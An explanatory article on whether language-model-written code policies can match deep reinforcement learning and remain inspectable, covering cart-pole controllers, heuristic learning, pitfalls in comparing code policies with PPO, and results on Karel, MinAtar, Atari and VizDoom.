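# Can programs written by language models scale into autonomous agents that people can inspect?

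## What a code policy is and what the scaling claim asserts

A code policy is a computer program that controls an agent. It takes input, such as a robot's sensor readings or a game screen, and returns the agent's next action. Large language models can now write, run and improve such programs, and the finished program runs without a language model. Some researchers see this as a way to achieve, with fewer resources, results that would otherwise require long neural-network training. Others are interested because people can read the program's source code.

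The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, which is the part of the world's state it can see (such as a camera image or a list of joint angles). It then takes an action and gets a number called the reward. The return is the total reward over one episode, meaning one game or one attempt at the task. A policy is whatever turns observations into actions. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as π(s) = a, which gives an action for each state, or as π(a|s), which gives the probability of each action in a state.

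That definition leaves the form of a policy open. In deep reinforcement learning (deep RL), the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights to increase the return. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual baseline, runs the current network, adjusts the weights to favor actions that turned out better than expected, and limits the size of each update. The result is a long list of numbers. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) argues that other agents cannot interpret such a list and proposes using source code instead.

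A code policy is a program that maps observations, plus any memory it has stored, to actions, and runs without calling a language model. The language model that writes it is called the author model. This is often a coding agent, a language model with tools for opening files, editing them and running commands. *EliteTable* (2026) uses a fairly typical set-up, in which the policy is a Python class with one method that returns an action. The policy may store notes during an episode but must erase them before the next one, and it has no access to the reward while it runs.

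### One task, two policies

Cart-pole is the standard beginner's problem. A pole stands hinged on a cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole up. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole* page, from a widely used library of test environments, lists four observations: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Each step earns one point. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps, so 500 is a perfect score. Here is a complete code policy for it:

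```
def act(obs):
    x, x_dot, theta, theta_dot = obs
    s = 1.0*x + 1.7*x_dot + 19*theta + 3.5*theta_dot
    return 1 if s > 0 else 0      # 1 = push right, 0 = push left
```

The four coefficients come from *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026). Kundu gave Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, a blank neural network and asked for weights that would balance the pole, with no training or trial runs. The network had four inputs, two layers of 64 units and two outputs (4-64-64-2), for a total of 4,610 parameters. Claude set all but six to zero, and those six implement the rule above. All three attempts scored 500, as did a network of the same shape that Kundu trained with PPO for five million steps. The rule is a textbook controller, and Claude's response identified it as one, so the result shows recall more than discovery.

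The two policies earn the same score, but a reader learns very different things from them. The rule pushes the cart towards the side the pole is leaning to. The pole's angle dominates, since a cart one unit off centre counts for as much as a lean of 1/19 radian, about three degrees. A careful reader can also find a fault. If the cart is at rest a hundredth of a unit inside the right-hand limit with the pole upright, the sum is positive, so the rule pushes right and the cart crosses the limit within three steps. Ordinary testing would probably never reach that state, because episodes start within 0.05 of the centre.

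Anyone can also work out the trained network's action for a given observation by multiplying through its weights, but no line in it shows what matters. Kundu asked Claude to read networks of this kind, after padding their inputs and outputs so that the shape would not give the task away. Claude did not name cart-pole in any of the ten main attempts. This is weak evidence that the networks are unreadable, because the padding itself misled Claude, and Claude did name three of four Atari games from other networks' weights (partly by recalling the games' memory maps). Claude's own six-number network is also a neural network, but anyone can read its rule because it is so short.

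Program length varies even on cart-pole. *BASIL* (2025), which evolves rules without a language model, scored 500 with a single rule of two conditions, compared with over 30,000 parameters in a trained network. The best cart-pole program in *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) is much longer, with named gains, a short forecast of the pole's angle, a term for the previous push and special handling for imminent falls.

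### Where the definition draws its line

*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes a program that is harder to inspect than the fixed rule above. It makes Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, walk. A rhythmic gait supplies the basic movement. At every step, the program also generates dozens of small random corrections to that gait, simulates each of them a few steps ahead in a physics model, and carries out the first action of the best one. This method is called model-predictive control (MPC). The program counts as a code policy because no language model takes part in choosing the actions. A reader can learn from the source how the program chooses an action, but has to run the simulation to find out which action it will choose.

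A program that brakes when a trained vision network detects a pedestrian also counts as a code policy. A reviewer can check how the program responds to a detection, but not when the network will produce one. Weng expects robots to end up with something like this, with small networks for perception and code for the rules around them. Some researchers deliberately exclude neural networks. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) restricts the author model to explicit control rules, while noting that coding agents could also write neural networks. The restriction makes sense because a program doesn't necessarily contain readable rules. In one experiment in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), the author model had recorded data and the environment's source code but could not try anything out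 in the environment. It produced a kernel ridge regression, a statistical fit that predicts each action from past examples. This policy is code and calls no language model, but it has hardly any rules to read.

A language model that picks each action itself falls outside the definition. In *LangMARL* (2026), for example, the "policy" is a passage of instructions in English, and the system queries a language model with it at every step. The instructions are readable, but the model's weights determine the action, so a reader who wants to know why it was chosen still has to interpret a list of numbers. *Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM* (2025) includes an example. The researchers described a cart-pole state to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, with the pole leaning slightly right and rotating right. The model's response went through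 the four numbers in orderly prose and concluded that the cart should go left, which would tip the pole further. The four-line rule gives s ≈ 0.52 for the same state and pushes right. One mistake by a small model is little evidence about language models in general, but in this case the text around the decision did not determine it.

### How an author model writes a policy

Zhang and colleagues describe the clearest version of the authoring loop. The coding agent studies the task (in their main condition, by reading the environment's source code) and writes a first program, c⁽⁰⁾. It runs the program and checks the scores and recorded episodes for situations where the program chose badly. Then it edits the code to get c⁽¹⁾, and repeats the process. After K revisions, it keeps whichever candidate scored best during development, which need not be the last. The researchers then freeze that program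 and test it on random starting conditions whose results the agent never sees.

A revision can be very small. On BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot, an early program let the walker fall because its torso got ahead of the supporting foot. The agent reviewed the failures and lowered a forward-speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two rules. The walker then stayed up until the 1,600-step limit in the run that Zhang and colleagues illustrate.

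Repeated revision matters more than the first draft, at least when a weaker model writes the policy. In *LangProp*, Ishida, Corrado and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write a cart-pole policy, and its first attempt scored 9.9 out of 500, below the 22.5 that Kundu measured for random pushing. Their system kept several candidates ranked by average score and sent the best ones back to the model with their worst failures and any error messages. Nine of ten runs reached a perfect policy within ten updates and 10,000 environment steps (single actions in the task), while PPO needed about 80,000 steps. The resulting program was a PID controller, the standard feedback formula in control engineering. Ishida and colleagues also stress that once the policy is running, nobody has to pay for or wait on a language model.

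The author model usually starts with a lot of information about the task, though. The prompts in *EliteTable* include the task's documentation and, for the walking robot, the order of the motors and the details of the reward. A PPO network gets none of this, which complicates any comparison of step counts.

### Heuristic learning and the cost of upkeep

Weng, who maintains a library of game environments called EnvPool, calls this way of working heuristic learning. A coding agent improves a software system by editing it directly, without training a neural network. Deep RL learns mainly from a fixed reward, but heuristic learning can also use failed tests, logs, videos of lost games and remarks from people. The agent improves what Weng calls a heuristic system, which includes the policy, the code that interprets observations, the tests, the replays and the written record of what the agent has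 already tried. His Atari experiments made the idea known, and other groups have since adopted the term, as in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (2026), a study of a long-running game competition.

People have written rules for machines since the expert systems of early AI, and Weng thinks this did not work before because the rules were too hard to maintain. Someone adds a rule for one case and breaks another, adds a condition to fix that, and after enough rounds nobody is willing to delete anything. He argues that many of these rules were good enough, but people could not keep up with the maintenance. Coding agents can, because they can reread the code, rerun the tests and try again with little effort. Weng measures the maintenance burden by how many interdependent rules, states and tests an edit has to take into account, rather than by length, so a tidy 500-line program may be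 easier to maintain than a tangled one of 80 lines. A system that only grows will eventually become too hard for the agent to maintain as well.

This explanation is plausible, but it comes from a personal essay whose experiments are search runs on fixed benchmarks. They show that an agent can build such a system, but they provide much less evidence about whether an agent can maintain it for years. Maintenance is also only part of the explanation. Weng says he cannot imagine pure Python code solving ImageNet, the benchmark of sorting photographs into categories, and easier maintenance doesn't help when neither people nor models know how to write the rules.

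The idea also has more recent precedents. In 2018, Verma and colleagues searched for policies written as short programs, and Bastani and colleagues trained a neural network, then extracted a decision tree that imitated it. *DiPRL* (2026), like Verma's work, expresses policies as programs, using a small special-purpose language. Researchers began using language models with *Code as Policies* (2022), in which a model wrote control programs for robots, and *Voyager* (2023), in which a model built a library of reusable skills in the game Minecraft.

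### The argument in four premises

The hope for AI safety is that code policies could scale, so that capable agents would come with source code people can check. None of the works above sets out the full argument, so what follows is a reconstruction of what it requires.

1. Performance: code policies match deep RL.
2. Growth: they still match it as tasks get harder.
3. Inspection: people can still check the programs that do so.
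4. Substitution: the program, and not an opaque model, is the agent that developers deploy.

Each of these can fail while the others hold. Performance fails when the model writing the program neither knows a good solution nor finds one. Kundu asked Claude to write a controller for Acrobot, a two-link arm that has to swing itself upright, without testing it. Claude's best attempt followed sensible physics and succeeded in 93% of episodes, but it was still much slower than a PPO network trained for only 100,000 steps. Given five batches of test runs, Claude wrote a controller that beat that network, though not a fully trained one, so such failures may be temporary.

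A perfect score on an easy task such as cart-pole does not show that a method scales, because a method that fails on harder tasks can also achieve it.

Inspection has to hold for the same programs that satisfy the first two premises, and it is easy to slip here, by quoting the score of a large program and the readability of a small one. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes its cart-pole tree in a few plain sentences, but for a harder version, in which the pole has to be swung up first, the researchers needed a larger tree. Weng's maintenance argument may even cut the wrong way. If code becomes cheap to own because an agent does the rereading, the cost of reading it has not fallen for a human reviewer. (A good deal also depends on whether "inspect" means predicting, explaining or proving what a program does.)

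Substitution gets the least attention of the four. A readable program helps only if the program itself acts in the world. A developer could use one to explain a neural network but then deploy the network. Heuristic learning raises a subtler version of this problem. Weng imagines a robot whose control code a language model keeps rewriting after deployment in response to new failures. Each version of the code might be readable, but a language model would still decide what the next version does.

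## What it means to be competitive with deep reinforcement learning

The performance premise is that code policies match deep RL, but researchers use "match" and "competitive" for at least four different results. The first is final return, the score a method has reached when its budget runs out. The second is return at a fixed number of environment steps, usually called sample efficiency, which measures how much a method achieves with limited experience. The third is the total money or computing time used, including the author model's work on the program. The fourth is performance on variants of the task not used during development, such as a larger maze.

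A method can win on one of these and lose on another. Suppose that a coding agent and PPO work on the same task, where 100 is a perfect return, and that their learning curves pass through these invented points:

| Environment steps | Code policy | PPO network |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 60 | 5 |
| 1 million | 78 | 40 |
| 4 million | 80 | 80 |
| 10 million | 80 | 95 |

Code wins easily at one million steps but loses at ten million, so the reported winner depends on when the researcher stops training. The comparison also depends on how much money and time each method takes. If the language model cost $12 and running ten million steps in the simulator cost $1, the network was cheaper as well as better. If each step takes a second on a physical robot, ten million steps take 116 days, and the code policy may be the only practical option. The curves don't show how either method performs on unseen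 variants.

Learning curves also cross in real experiments. On BipedalWalker, the code policies of Zhang and colleagues took an average of 530,000 steps to reach a return of about 171. PPO took 633,000 steps, and DreamerV3, a deep RL method that learns a model of the environment and trains inside it, took 2.2 million, but DreamerV3 finished with the highest return.

The amount of experience each method is allowed can decide which one wins. *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for coding agents that write policies, allows 128 episodes per task and leaves out deep RL because standard training would not converge on so little experience. With much larger budgets, the "final" return depends on when training stops. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), a deep RL agent scored about 6,400 on the game Bank Heist after 200 million frames and about 45,000 after a billion.

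Most comparisons count steps and leave out the computation used by the language model that writes the program, as *Learning Beyond Gradients* acknowledges for its Atari runs. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* reports that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, cost $11.90 per task on average. On one task, Codex produced 74,000 tokens (word fragments) of output but took in 21 million tokens of stored context, so nearly all the tokens it processed were context it was rereading. The average price is small compared with the cost of a long fluid simulation, but large compared with that of a few minutes of Atari. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) compares methods by time instead, giving each one 20 minutes per game. The coding agent tested the fewest policies in that time, so it would look efficient if only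 trials were counted, but the 20 minutes also include the time it spends thinking.

A program's results on unseen variants depend on whether the coding agent that wrote it may revise it. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a program dodged moving obstacles in every episode on an 8×8 grid but succeeded in only 15% of episodes on a 6×6 grid with a randomized layout. The coding agent then revised it once, without any trial runs, and success returned to 100%. Of the two 6×6 results, only the 15% measures the program without further help from the agent. Neither result shows an advantage over deep RL, because the comparison includes no network on those variants.

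### Scores relative to a human player

Atari games use very different scoring systems, so researchers rescale each score before combining them. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual formula for the human-normalized score (HNS):

HNS = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

For Breakout, a game where the player clears a wall of bricks with a ball and paddle, the standard reference scores are 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a human. Weng's best program scored 864, the maximum, so its human-normalized score (HNS) is (864 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 29.9.

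That number reflects the low human reference score as much as the quality of the program. An earlier version scored 387, already an HNS of 13.4, even though it kept returning the ball along a repeating path that hit no more bricks.

A few such games can dominate an average. Take five games with HNS values of 29.9, 1.2, 0.8, 0.1 and 0. The mean is 6.4, but the median is 0.8, and it would still be 0.8 if the top value fell to 2. The median also hides failures, because, as *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) points out, a method can score zero on nearly half the games without changing it. Many researchers therefore use the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores and averages the rest. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that medians from a handful of runs can be badly wrong and that the interquartile mean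 is much more stable. But the interquartile mean discards the worst quarter of the scores, so only the scores for individual games show where a method fails completely.

### What makes comparisons uneven

Prior knowledge is the biggest advantage code policies have. PPO normally starts from random weights, while the language model that writes the code has been trained on text about control theory, game strategy and often the benchmark itself. In *When are LLM’s sufficient policy optimizers for sequential RL tasks?*, Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026) report that a model reproduced a maze's published layout without internet access, after which they switched to a new maze. Deep RL also has uncounted help, because people have spent years tuning its settings on these benchmarks. Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill themselves tried 81 PPO settings on each of their grid worlds.

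Programs can also be given more useful observations. A network that learns from Atari images has to learn to detect the ball, whereas a program may get a list of objects or the console's 128 bytes of memory, some of which hold the ball's position. This advantage may be smaller than it seems, since across Weng's 57 games, the programs that worked from screen images had a higher median than those that read memory. Programs can also have access to more history. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control* describes its observations as identical for programs and networks, but its programs may also use past observations and rewards, while a standard PPO network receives only the current observation or the last few frames.

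Reading the simulator's source code can help a language model write a better policy. Zhang and colleagues tested this on 16 tasks by withholding the code from some agents. Access to the code raised the average score on eight tasks, lowered it on three and made no difference on five. It mattered far more when the agent had only recorded data. In a kitchen task where a robot arm has to complete four jobs, policies written with the source code completed all four in 92% of episodes, compared with 3% for policies written without it. These tests may understate the advantage, since the benchmarks are public and a model may remember code it wasn't shown.

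The finished program can also run a copy of the simulator while it acts, as the one for Weng's walking robot does, which makes its step count hard to interpret. Before every action, one version compared 48 plans of eight steps each, or 384 simulated steps for each real one. Testing it for five episodes added 5,000 steps to Weng's count, while the planner simulated about 1.9 million. DreamerV3's imagined steps aren't counted either, but it has to learn its model from real steps, which are. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control* avoids the problem by banning copies of the simulator and counting every step for both sides, including those in abandoned trials. Under these rules, the best program beat the best of three deep RL methods on eight of 13 tasks, tied on two and lost on three.

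Even an ordinary step can vary in length. Atari researchers usually have the agent repeat each action for four frames and count that as one step, but Weng's programs choose a new action on every frame. If the PPO runs followed the usual practice, the same number of steps gave them four times as much playing time. This would favour the network, though the program could react more quickly.

Weng also turned off sticky actions, which sometimes make the console repeat the previous action instead of the one the agent has just chosen. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) introduced them to make Atari less predictable. Without them, a memorized route can work, and code can easily store one. Weng's 400-point program for Montezuma's Revenge is essentially a recording of 86 moves.

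Finally, a method can look competitive because the baseline is weak. PPO is popular because it is simple and dependable, but other deep RL methods need much less experience. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) reports interquartile means of 0.72 to 0.96 HNS on Atari 100K, which allows 100,000 steps on each of 26 games. Weng's programs had a median of about 0.32 after a million steps. The results cover different games and use different averages, so they don't rank the methods, but they suggest that beating PPO early in training is a low standard.

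The baseline can also fail at the task. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on the hardest version of BipedalWalker, PPO's average return was −96, about what a robot gets for falling over at the start. The programs averaged −13, which is better but still far below the roughly 300 a robot gets for finishing the course. The programs beat the simpler deep RL baseline on 15 of the 16 tasks, but a model-based method such as DreamerV3 beat them on four.

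### Choosing the best of several runs

Coding agents and deep RL both give different results from run to run, so reporting only the best run raises the score. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The expected best of k runs is μ + cₖσ, where

cₖ = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx

Here φ is the standard normal density, and Φ(x) is the probability that a run scores below x. The power k − 1 appears because the other k − 1 runs must all score below the best one. The value of cₖ is 0 for one run, about 0.85 for three, 1.27 for six and 1.54 for ten.

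If a coding agent's runs average 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the best of six will average about 125. A network whose runs average 110 is better on a typical attempt, but it loses if its researchers report the mean. Weng made six runs per game, and his median HNS rises from 0.83 to 1.18 when he takes the best single run instead of the better type of observation. (The first figure already involves a choice between two.)

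How much this matters depends on why the scores differ. If one program really is better, a developer can deploy it, though finding it takes all six runs. If it only had lucky test episodes, its advantage will disappear in the next test. Wang and colleagues guarded against luck by choosing each agent's best version on 16 hidden episodes and then scoring it on 32 others. But they ran each agent only once per task, so their scores don't show how much a second run would differ.

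### What an uneven comparison can show

Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill call their own comparison "intentionally asymmetric" and defend it on practical grounds. Someone who needs a controller can use whichever tool works, and has no reason to handicap a language model because its training data included textbooks. The researchers also want to know how far pretraining can replace experience, and equalizing prior knowledge would remove what they are measuring. This is a good defence, because a developer who wants an agent that people can inspect doesn't need the program to have won on equal terms, as long as it performs well enough to use.

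But such a comparison does not show that code is a better representation than a neural network, because the search method changes along with the form of the policy. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control* claims that its comparison "isolates the effect of the controller representation itself". That claim is too strong even with equal simulation budgets, because it compares a language model with knowledge of control theory to an algorithm that starts with none. In Kundu's cart-pole experiment, the textbook rule got a perfect score even when written as network weights, so on that task the knowledge was enough and the form made no difference.

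The source of an advantage also affects the growth premise. If code policies do well because their author models remember solutions, the advantage should shrink on tasks that nobody has solved. If they do well because the models can work out solutions from feedback, it may last longer. Six questions help in reading the results:

1. Does the claim concern final return, return at a fixed number of steps, total cost or unseen variants?
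2. Could the author model have known the solution, or the environment's code, beforehand?
3. Did the program and the network have the same observations, memory and access to the simulator?
4. Does a step mean the same thing for both, and who pays for simulated steps and the language model?
5. How many runs did the researchers choose from, and did they test the winner again on new episodes?
6. Is the baseline a strong method for that budget, and does it actually succeed at the task?

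## Grid worlds and video games, from Karel to Atari

Games differ greatly in how much a program has to extract from its observations. The simplest grid worlds give it answers to a few yes-or-no questions, while a first-person shooter gives it pixels, in which it has to find the enemies before it can decide how to respond. Code policies have succeeded mostly where the observation is already close to a list of facts, although their results on Atari images are better than that pattern would suggest.

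### Karel, a robot on a grid

Karel is a programming language for beginners in which a robot moves around a grid, picking up markers and putting them down. The robot can check whether a wall blocks the cell in front of it or to its left or right, and whether it is standing on a marker. Karel has loops and conditions but no variables, so a program can't store what it has observed. The policies are short and easy to read, but the best search methods needed tens of millions of test runs to find them, with many runs for each candidate program. The searches needed so many because they started from random code and had no information about the task beyond the score.

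Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, gave the search a better starting point by describing each task to GPT-4 and using the programs it wrote as the first candidates. GPT-4's training data included a great deal of Python and very little Karel, so they asked for Python that stayed within Karel's limits, with one function, no variables and no "and" or "or". A converter then translated each loop, condition and command into Karel. GPT-4 also wrote its own Karel translation as a backup for programs the converter couldn't handle. On a task called Snake, 99% of the programs produced this way ran, compared with 30% when GPT-4 wrote Karel directly. The gap was smaller on most other tasks, and on one, writing Karel directly worked better.

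The drafts often had the right plan but poor details. In the DoorKey task, the robot has to pick up a marker in the left-hand room, which opens a door, and then put a marker down on a second one in the right-hand room. Each half is worth 0.5. GPT-4's program walks forward, turning left at walls, until it reaches a marker. It picks the marker up, walks the same way until it reaches another, and puts a marker down. This order is correct, but a robot that turns only at walls soon ends up circling the edge of the room and can miss a marker in the middle.

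Hill climbing fixes these details. It picks a random part of the program, replaces it with randomly generated code and runs the result. It tries up to k variants and moves to the first one that scores higher than the current program. If none does, it abandons that draft and starts from the next best one. A small k is efficient when a draft is nearly right, and a large k helps when it is further off, so Liu and colleagues made k grow during the search. Their formula simplifies to

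k(n) = 32 × 64^r(n), where r(n) = ½ [1 + sin(π (log n / log N − ½))]

Here n is the number of programs tried so far, and N is the limit of one million. The search tries 32 variants at a time at the start, 256 after a thousand programs and 2,048 at the end. Eight versions of this curve showed no significant difference in results on the two tasks used to compare them.

With this method, the search solved DoorKey within about 500,000 programs, while none of the four earlier methods had solved it after a million. It also solved all six of the standard Karel tasks, three of which GPT-4's drafts had already solved without search. DoorKey required both GPT-4's drafts and the search. Searching from random programs did much worse, and GPT-4 stopped improving within two rounds when it revised its own programs using scores and records of what the robot did. Memorization probably doesn't explain the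 result, since nobody had published solutions to the harder tasks before GPT-4's training data ended, and the method also worked on two tasks that Liu and colleagues invented.

This is a large gain over blind search, but it provides little evidence about deep RL, because all four of the earlier methods also search for programs. Counting programs also understates the amount of testing. Each program is run on 32 starting layouts, so 500,000 programs amount to 16 million episodes. Liu and colleagues doubted that the approach would extend to low-level control, such as setting the torque of a motor.

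### Atari with the objects already labelled

MinAtar is a set of five simplified Atari games on a 10×10 grid, with a label for the object in each cell. A program playing them doesn't have to recognize objects, but it does have to respond to moving enemies and balls. *From Code to Play* (Eberhardinger, Goodman and colleagues, 2024) tested 11 language models on writing Python policies for these games. Each model received the rules and the opening position as text, wrote a program, and then tried to improve it over ten rounds using the score and a record of the actions. This process was repeated ten times per game for each model. The table gives the best program's score for each game and the average score of all ten programs by the same model.

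| Game | Model | Best program | Average of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | o1-mini | 5.73 | 1.49 |
| Freeway | GPT-4o | 10.05 | 7.75 |
| Breakout | o1-mini | 21.81 | 8.58 |
| Asterix | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.37 | 6.52 |
| Space Invaders | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29.07 | 22.38 |

The better programs looked ahead. The best one for Breakout simulated the ball's path until it reached the paddle's row, and the best one for Freeway, in which a chicken crosses a road, moved forward only when the next three cells were empty. Eberhardinger and colleagues report that the scores were comparable to some published deep RL baselines, and better than all of them on Breakout. The programs did worst on Seaquest, where a submarine must bring six divers to the surface while shooting at enemies.

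The gap between the two columns of scores shows how much depended on luck. On Breakout, a typical program by o1-mini scored well under half as much as its best one. Several short searches also worked better than one long one, which suggests that the models were not very good at improving a poor first draft. In another task, the programs had to steer a drifting spaceship to a target and stop it there. No program did this in all five test episodes, even though the prompt suggested which search algorithms to use. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly useful as a baseline for measuring what has changed.

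*Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization* (Kuang, Rong and colleagues, 2025) moved to full-size Atari games but still relied on labelled objects. Separate software gave the programs the position, size and velocity of every object on the screen. The paper compared the programs with PPO and with DQN, an older deep RL algorithm that learns how much reward to expect from each action. The table gives scores, with training times in brackets.

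| Game | Code policy | DQN | PPO | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 (43 min) | 20 (10 h 6 min) | 19 (2 h 24 min) | 14.6 |
| Breakout | 353 (1 h 31 min) | 302 (26 h 54 min) | 443 (3 h 8 min) | 30.5 |
| Space Invaders | 1,200 (36 min) | 1,383 (26 h 52 min) | 939 (5 h 39 min) | 1,669 |

The program's scores are competitive, since it beat at least one of the two networks on every game, and 21 is a perfect score at Pong. Its advantage in training time is less certain. Kuang and colleagues note that a well-optimized deep RL system running 32 copies of Breakout at once can reach about 450 points in 33 minutes, which is faster than their program and a higher score.

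People divided each policy into functions, such as one that predicts the ball's path and another that moves the paddle. For Breakout, they added a function for aiming at valuable bricks and tunneling through the bricks. They also wrote different feedback messages for low, medium and high scores. In Pong, the program never scored above 7 points when the language model received only the rewards from short stretches of play. It reached 21 once the model also received the full-game score and these messages. Within that structure, though, the model inferred some of the physics from the records of play. In Breakout, it was not given the position of the right-hand wall but found it exactly from the points where the ball changed direction.

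### Breakout from 387 to 864

*Learning Beyond Gradients* follows the development of a single program in much more detail. Weng first asked Codex, running GPT-5.4, to write a strategy for Breakout, and the result was mediocre. He then asked it to test what each action did, find the ball and the paddle, write a policy, play full games, record every trial, watch the videos, fix what had gone wrong and simplify the code.

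Codex began by locating the ball, paddle and bricks on the screen by color. It then searched the console's memory for values that changed along with those positions. The first policy predicted where the ball would land and moved the paddle there. It scored 99 after about 16,000 steps of experience. Removing an offset from the policy's aim raised the score to 387, at about 43,000 steps.

At a score of 387, the program almost never missed, but the ball was stuck in the repeating path mentioned earlier. Weng remarks that a person might have kept tuning the accuracy of the returns. Codex used the video and the last few dozen steps to identify the need to disturb the ball's path, and added a rule that takes effect after 1,024 steps without a point. The paddle then aims 12 pixels to one side of the predicted landing point, later 12 pixels to the other side, then 6 pixels each way. This broke the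 loop, and the score rose to 507.

Next, the program sent the paddle too far ahead of fast balls low on the screen, because it aimed where the ball would be six steps later. Codex reduced this to three steps for fast balls, and the score jumped to 839.

The last 25 points took more searching, and many of the changes Codex tried had no effect. The game has two walls of bricks, each worth 432 points. During the second wall, the deliberate off-center aim was pulling the paddle away from balls it needed to catch. Codex made the offset shrink to zero over the last eight steps before the ball arrived. It also added a two-pixel correction for the short delay between an action and the paddle's movement. The program then scored the maximum of 864 in all three games.

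These changes bear on the question, left open earlier, of whether author models remember solutions or work them out. Predicting a bouncing ball is textbook geometry, which a language model could easily have recalled. The rule for breaking loops and the fading offset look more like responses to particular failures. The size of each jump in score is not very informative, though, because Weng's instructions for reproducing 387, 507 and 839 each use one game from one fixed starting seed, so they don't show how much the average score improved.

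Codex later replaced the part that read the console's memory with one that found the same objects in the screen image. This version scored 310, then 428, and then 864 after seven games and 14,504 steps. Codex had already discovered the geometry, the loop-breaking rule and the fading offset in the earlier version, so those steps were only for adapting a finished strategy to a new kind of input. Weng warns against taking the result as evidence that a coding agent can master Breakout from images with almost no experience.

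### All 57 Atari games

Breakout suits this approach because a few lines of arithmetic can achieve a lot. Weng also ran Codex on the full set of 57 Atari games, with three runs per game using screen images and three using the console's memory, for a total of 342 runs. Nobody gave Codex hints during the runs. The prompt prohibited neural networks and reading the simulator's source code or details of the game's ROM. Codex had to count every step, including debugging steps, and continue to a budget of 20 million frames even if the score had stopped rising. After each new best score, it had to simplify the program and check that it still reached that score.

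The table compares the programs' median human-normalized scores (HNS) with those of two standard implementations of PPO. The programs' later scores are from about 9.7 million steps.

| Method | Near 1 million steps | Near 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Programs using screen images | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| Programs using console memory | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PPO (OpenAI Baselines) | lower | about 0.88 |
| PPO (CleanRL with EnvPool) | lower | about 0.92 |

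The programs were clearly ahead early on, but PPO had narrowly overtaken them by ten million steps. Weng also compares final results, using the better of the two kinds of input for each game. The programs' median is then 0.83, against 0.80 for OpenAI's implementation of PPO and 0.98 for CleanRL's. (The median of 1.18 mentioned earlier comes from picking the best of six runs.) OpenAI's implementation scores about 0.88 on the learning curve, so gaps of less than 0.1 probably don't mean much. Overall, the programs and PPO ended up close at the median.

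The programs' and PPO's scores differed widely on individual games. Both did far better than the human reference on Breakout, Krull, Double Dunk, Boxing and Demon Attack. The programs were relatively strong on Asterix, James Bond, Centipede, Bowling, Skiing and Tennis. PPO was much stronger on Atlantis, Video Pinball, Up'n Down, Assault, Road Runner and StarGunner. Weng doesn't explain the pattern. It may be that trial and error works well with frequent feedback, since several of PPO's best games are fast and give points constantly, but this is a guess from a dozen games.

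Weng's programs acted on every frame, so a million steps gave them about 4.6 hours of play. He does not say whether the PPO runs did the same. If they acted only on every fourth frame, their ten million steps covered about 185 hours of play, compared with 45 for the programs, so the programs came close to PPO with a quarter of the playing time.

The ensemble methods discussed earlier, which are designed to learn from little experience, also had less playing time. They had 100,000 steps per game, which is less than two hours of play at four frames per step. Weng's programs had more than twice as long and reached a lower median of 0.32. The two sets of results use different games and averages, but it would still be surprising if the programs were really ahead.

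All of this comes from a personal blog post, and Codex wrote the experiment reports. Weng has published the code, logs and videos, so other people can check the scores by running the programs. An earlier result from Kuang and colleagues offers some indirect support. They had already reached 353 on Breakout with a different method, and their program also worked by predicting the ball's path. The Atari runs may understate what is possible now, because Weng had not tested any model newer than GPT-5.4.

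### Where perception and exploration get hard

Atari screens are flat and have few colors, so a program can find a ball by looking for pixels of the right shade. VizDoom, a set of tasks based on the first-person shooter Doom, is harder because walls hide objects and objects change size as the player moves.

One of Weng's experiments there gives a rough measure of how much a program's score drops when it has to work from the screen instead of reading objects' positions directly. The task is a simple one in which the player has to collect a medical kit at the right moment. A program that could read the positions averaged about 1.01 over ten games. Codex then wrote a program that used only the screen and the player's health. It found the kit by its brightness, walked up to it and waited nearby until the player's health was low enough to make collecting it worthwhile. The strategy carried over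 to screen input, with an average score of 0.94, but the program didn't always perceive the scene well enough to use it, and its worst game scored only 0.29.

In a harder task, the player fights monsters while looking for ammunition and health. The program uses ordinary image-processing functions to pick out enemies, supplies and doorways by color. It shoots if it sees a monster, looks for supplies if they are low, and otherwise explores. It also reads a few public values, such as the player's health and number of kills. Earlier versions used the map, the positions of objects and special rules for particular starting seeds, but the final version uses none of these. Over ten games it averaged 557 points, with a low of 440. The result shows that hand-built vision can support a working player, but Weng gives no deep RL score for this task, so it doesn't show whether the program matches a trained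 network. The rules also depend on the game's color scheme and would probably fail if the lighting or textures changed.

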